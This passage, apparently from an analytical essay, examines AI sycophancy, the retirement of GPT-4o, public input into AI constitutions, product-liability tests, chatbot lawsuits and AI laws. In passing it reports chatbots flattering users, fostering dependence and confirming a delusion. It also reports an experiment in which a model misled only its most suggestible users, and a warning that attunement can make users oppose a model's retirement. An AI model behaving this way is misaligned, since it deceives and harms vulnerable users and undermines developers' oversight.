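The users' best argument is Mill's. Adults are allowed to climb mountains and take advice from foolish friends, so it is hard to see why they shouldn't talk to a program that flatters them. The users are mostly adults, they pay for the service, and they know what it does for them. The petition *Let Users Choose* proposes restricting GPT-4o to adults, putting it in an optional paid tier and making users clearly responsible for their conversations. Those terms deal with the obvious worries about children, cost and blame. Some of the benefits may also be real. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people could practise social skills with a friendly chatbot.

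OpenAI could answer that letting people use a model doesn't oblige it to keep supplying that model. A publisher that lets a novel go out of print doesn't violate its readers' freedom. But those readers keep their copies, while a ChatGPT user keeps only a transcript. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship". Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o through the API, which lets programmers connect their own software to a model, but OpenAI removed the version that matched the later ChatGPT from the API on 17 February. Wu reports that the newest fixed version still there dates from November 2024.

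This seems to give users a claim to have a model retired decently, but not to have the company run it forever. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Two weeks' notice was short for people who had built their work or their evenings around the model. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise of "plenty of notice".

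The welfare argument starts from how users came to want GPT-4o. If an assistant can change the tastes by which people judge it, their loyalty is weak evidence that it is good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model designed for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern. Mill's principle protects choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, but flattery can also hurt people who never agreed to it, such as a partner who doesn't get an apology because the assistant told the user none was needed.

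But users' protests at losing GPT-4o aren't evidence that their attachment to it was harmful, because people also protest when they lose something good, such as a library. Evidence of harm could come from comparing the sleep, work and friendships of GPT-4o's users with those of similar people who used another model. The three-week study of a sycophantic GPT-4o found no drop in wellbeing and only a small drop in social satisfaction. The current case for overruling the average adult is therefore weak.

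It is stronger for some people. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished hard paternalism, which overrules a competent adult's voluntary choice, from soft paternalism, which interferes only when the choice isn't voluntary enough to be the person's own. Mill would accept the second, as his bridge example shows, and he expressly excluded children from his principle. Soft paternalism asks how someone is choosing, which makes several facts about a user relevant:

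- **Age:** a fourteen-year-old may not understand that a company profits from the conversation, and can't consent to its risks as an adult can.
- **Dependence:** someone who has repeatedly tried to use a chatbot less and failed has already said what he prefers, and a limit would help him to act on it.
- **Vulnerability:** a person in a delusional or suicidal crisis may be unable to weigh a reply at all, though the same person may choose perfectly well a month later.

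Companies have to guess at all of these, and OpenAI now uses age prediction to identify users under 18. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of every 1,000 users are minors and that the system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. It would flag 45 minors and about 48 adults, so more than half of the flagged users would be adults, and five minors would still get the adult version. Asking for proof of age would reduce both errors, but users would have to give identity documents to a company that also stores their private conversations.

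For adults who show no signs of dependence or crisis, a developer has gentler options than removing the more flattering model, such as making the less flattering one the default and explaining the difference. Removal is easier to defend when a model endangers a minority of users whom the company can't identify. The experiment in which a model learned to mislead only the most suggestible 2% of its users shows how that could happen.

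### What each standard is worth to the developer

People weighing these arguments inside a company also have to consider its revenue. Wu cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and that its monthly total first passed $20 million in May 2024. The launch brought new features as well as a new personality, so the personality may not have caused the increase. But the figures show that a popular model brings in money immediately, whereas the harm from bad advice comes later and falls mostly on the user.

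The conflict of interest can also give a company reasons to retire a model even if most of its remaining users benefit from it. Keeping an old model running costs money, and by January 2026 several families were suing OpenAI over GPT-4o. We therefore can't treat either the launch or the retirement of GPT-4o as a disinterested judgement of what was good for users.

Switching to another standard changes the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. A company that judges its assistant by a specification writes the specification and usually grades the results. If the standard is the soundness of the inner workings, the company controls access to the model and decides which findings to publish. If the standard is a role norm, the company has an incentive to choose an undemanding role. It might advertise an expert adviser, for instance, but describe the product as entertainment in the terms of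 use. An outside auditor would help in each case, but only if the company can't choose or dismiss the auditor.

### Asking the public

Some developers have tried to involve the public in setting the standard. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

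They didn't simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and each statement's score was

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A contains 65% of the voters. A statement supported by 95% of group A and 30% of group B has 72% support overall but scores 0.29 (0.95 × 0.30). A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would have as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95.

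Huang and colleagues found that a model trained on the public's rules was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's rules, and about equal in language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, the model trained on the public's rules tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules.

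*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the chosen principles govern the model even for people who reject some or all of them. The scoring rule reduces this problem by giving either group a near-veto, but it also favours principles that few people dispute. If 40% of people strongly wanted an assistant to criticise their work bluntly and the rest disliked the idea, that principle would not be chosen. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the method offers no formal guarantees and suggests treating the choice of principles as an election with several winners. Methods for such elections can ensure, for example, that a large minority gets some of the principles it wants.

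For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about replies instead of rules. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to requests on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The participants never reviewed the Spec itself, so the study compares their rankings with one model's reading of it.

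OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and sent them through its internal review, which accepted some and rejected others. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the rejected ones included customised political content and erotica, because of the risk. That may have been wise, since the participants had judged individual replies without considering, say, what personalised persuasion would do to an election. But OpenAI only consulted the public. It chose the questions, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, and it didn't ask participants whether the amendments reflected what they meant. The company acknowledges most of these limits.

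Surveys like this also collect quick reactions from onlookers. Longer discussion might help, but few people have time for it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, tried AI representatives instead. In the study, 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: joining a discussion with four AI agents, briefing an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone.

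Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they preferred a representative to the single system. The representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single system and direct discussion on satisfaction, and 82% on fairness. But in 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when instructed to write long messages or be less cooperative, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other models. People who knew how to brief an agent, or could afford a better one, would therefore have more influence. The task also had little to do with chatbot manners, which each user has to live with.

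*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process that continues as models and opinions change. That would suit rules about harm to outsiders, where the public has an obvious stake. It seems less suited to deciding how warmly an assistant speaks to one adult in private, because a majority has no better claim to settle that than the company does.

### Three tests for a defective product

Injured people are already asking courts for compensation, so courts can't wait for agreement on these questions. US law varies by state, but apart from claims that the maker failed to warn of a danger, courts use three main tests to decide whether a product is defective.

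The oldest idea of a defect is that the product departs from its intended design, as when one bottle in a batch has a hairline crack. Lawyers call this a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable however careful it was. The woman's lawyer could argue that the assistant departed from the company's specification, which required it to point out costly mistakes. The company would answer that every copy of the model behaves in the same way, so there is no defective copy to compare with sound ones. This is a legal version of Floridi and colleagues' argument about software, and it would probably succeed. A server fault that gave some customers worse answers than others would fit the test better.

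Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test depends on what users expect, so their satisfaction is irrelevant. The woman was delighted, but an ordinary user would still expect an appraisal to include the costs printed in the plan. However, as people learn that assistants flatter, they expect less, and the same flattery becomes harder to call a defect. California's Supreme Court also limited the test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to cases where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform, and few people have settled expectations of a technology that changes every few months.

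The third test weighs risk against utility. In the version the American Law Institute published in 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Suppose checking the sums in a business plan costs 1p in computing, and one check in a thousand prevents a loss of £2,000. Each check saves £2 on average, so omitting it looks unreasonable. Lawyers could also point to a less sycophantic version of the same model. OpenAI showed that such an alternative existed when it replaced its April 2025 update with the previous version.

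This test can fault a product that meets its specifications, which Crosby's definition of quality could not. Pintos met their specifications, but in 1978 a California jury found Ford liable for a burned passenger's injuries after hearing that a few dollars a car would have made the fuel tank much safer. People can still argue about what counts as utility under the test. A company might say that users enjoy the flattering version more, and a court would have to decide how much a pleasant conversation weighs against bad advice.

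The woman would probably lose whichever of the three tests applied, because product liability covers injury and damage to other property but generally not business losses. The tests would matter if she had planned to transport cooked chicken in an unrefrigerated van, the assistant had praised the plan, and her customers had fallen ill.

Even then, the company could argue that advice isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't products, though it suggested that software might be one if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

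For a purely financial loss, the law on deceptive advertising is more promising. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had sold an AI service as "the world's first robot lawyer", because the company had never tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 under an order that became final in 2025. The regulator was in effect enforcing a role norm, which it could do because the company had advertised the service as a lawyer.

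### From addictive feeds to chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided which test, if any, the app failed.

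The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o was defective because the company designed it to foster psychological dependence. Seven more suits followed in November. In December, the estate of a woman killed by her son alleged that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. OpenAI disputes the Raines' claims, arguing that Adam broke its terms of use, which required parental consent and forbade getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

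That defence resembles Baker's view that misuse doesn't count as malfunction, but makers are generally expected by law to plan for misuse they can foresee. A company that knows teenagers use its chatbot can't rely entirely on a clause forbidding it.

Juries have now heard similar claims against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps' design had addicted her as a child. It awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for the larger share. The same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. The companies rejected both verdicts.

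The Los Angeles case matters for chatbots because the plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling rather than users' posts. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for those posts. Chatbot companies will find it harder to rely on that law because their own models write the replies. The verdict also rejects engagement as a standard of success, at least for children, since the plaintiff's lawyers blamed the harm on the features that kept her on the apps. But one jury's finding of negligence doesn't bind other courts, and proving that a product caused someone's illness is difficult in every case.

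### What legislators require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making the design the standard. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, the technical documents and the sales material. A company therefore can't advertise a system as an expert adviser and then rely on a manual that claims less. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats the intended purpose as the baseline for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must assess such a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, monitor it afterwards, and assess it again after a "substantial modification".

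These duties don't apply yet, and they wouldn't cover the lunch plan, because general business advice isn't on the high-risk list. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, so a bank that used a similar system to decide whether to give the woman a personal loan would face stricter rules. Ferrario wants providers to state their purposes more precisely and in testable terms. An assessor can test almost nothing when the stated purpose is "helps with a wide range of tasks".

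The Act also sets limits that apply whatever a system's stated purpose. Since February 2025 it has banned manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty, where these seriously distort behaviour and cause significant harm. A provider is liable even for effects it didn't intend, so the criterion here is external and based on people's interests.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is a version of the consumer expectations test, but because it depends on what people are entitled to expect, companies can't escape liability just because the public has learned to expect little. Courts must consider foreseeable use and a product's ability to keep learning, and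 makers remain responsible for faults in their updates. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm, such as an illness caused by a chatbot, but not purely financial loss, such as money lost selling lunches.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 intervened more in users' lives than the European laws do. It barred companies from aiming to replace people's social contacts, control their psychology or make them dependent. It also required companies to watch for signs of dependence and step in, and to remind people to take a break after two hours. The draft therefore set standards for both the company's objective and the service's effect on users' welfare, regardless of what users preferred. A company has to monitor its users' emotions to enforce such a standard, which is a serious drawback,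 and a greater one where the state can demand the records.

US states have asked for less. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements, adds a break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors, and lets injured people sue. These are minimal role norms, under which a companion must not pass for a person and must respond properly in a crisis. An earlier version of California's bill would also have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a companion more, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.
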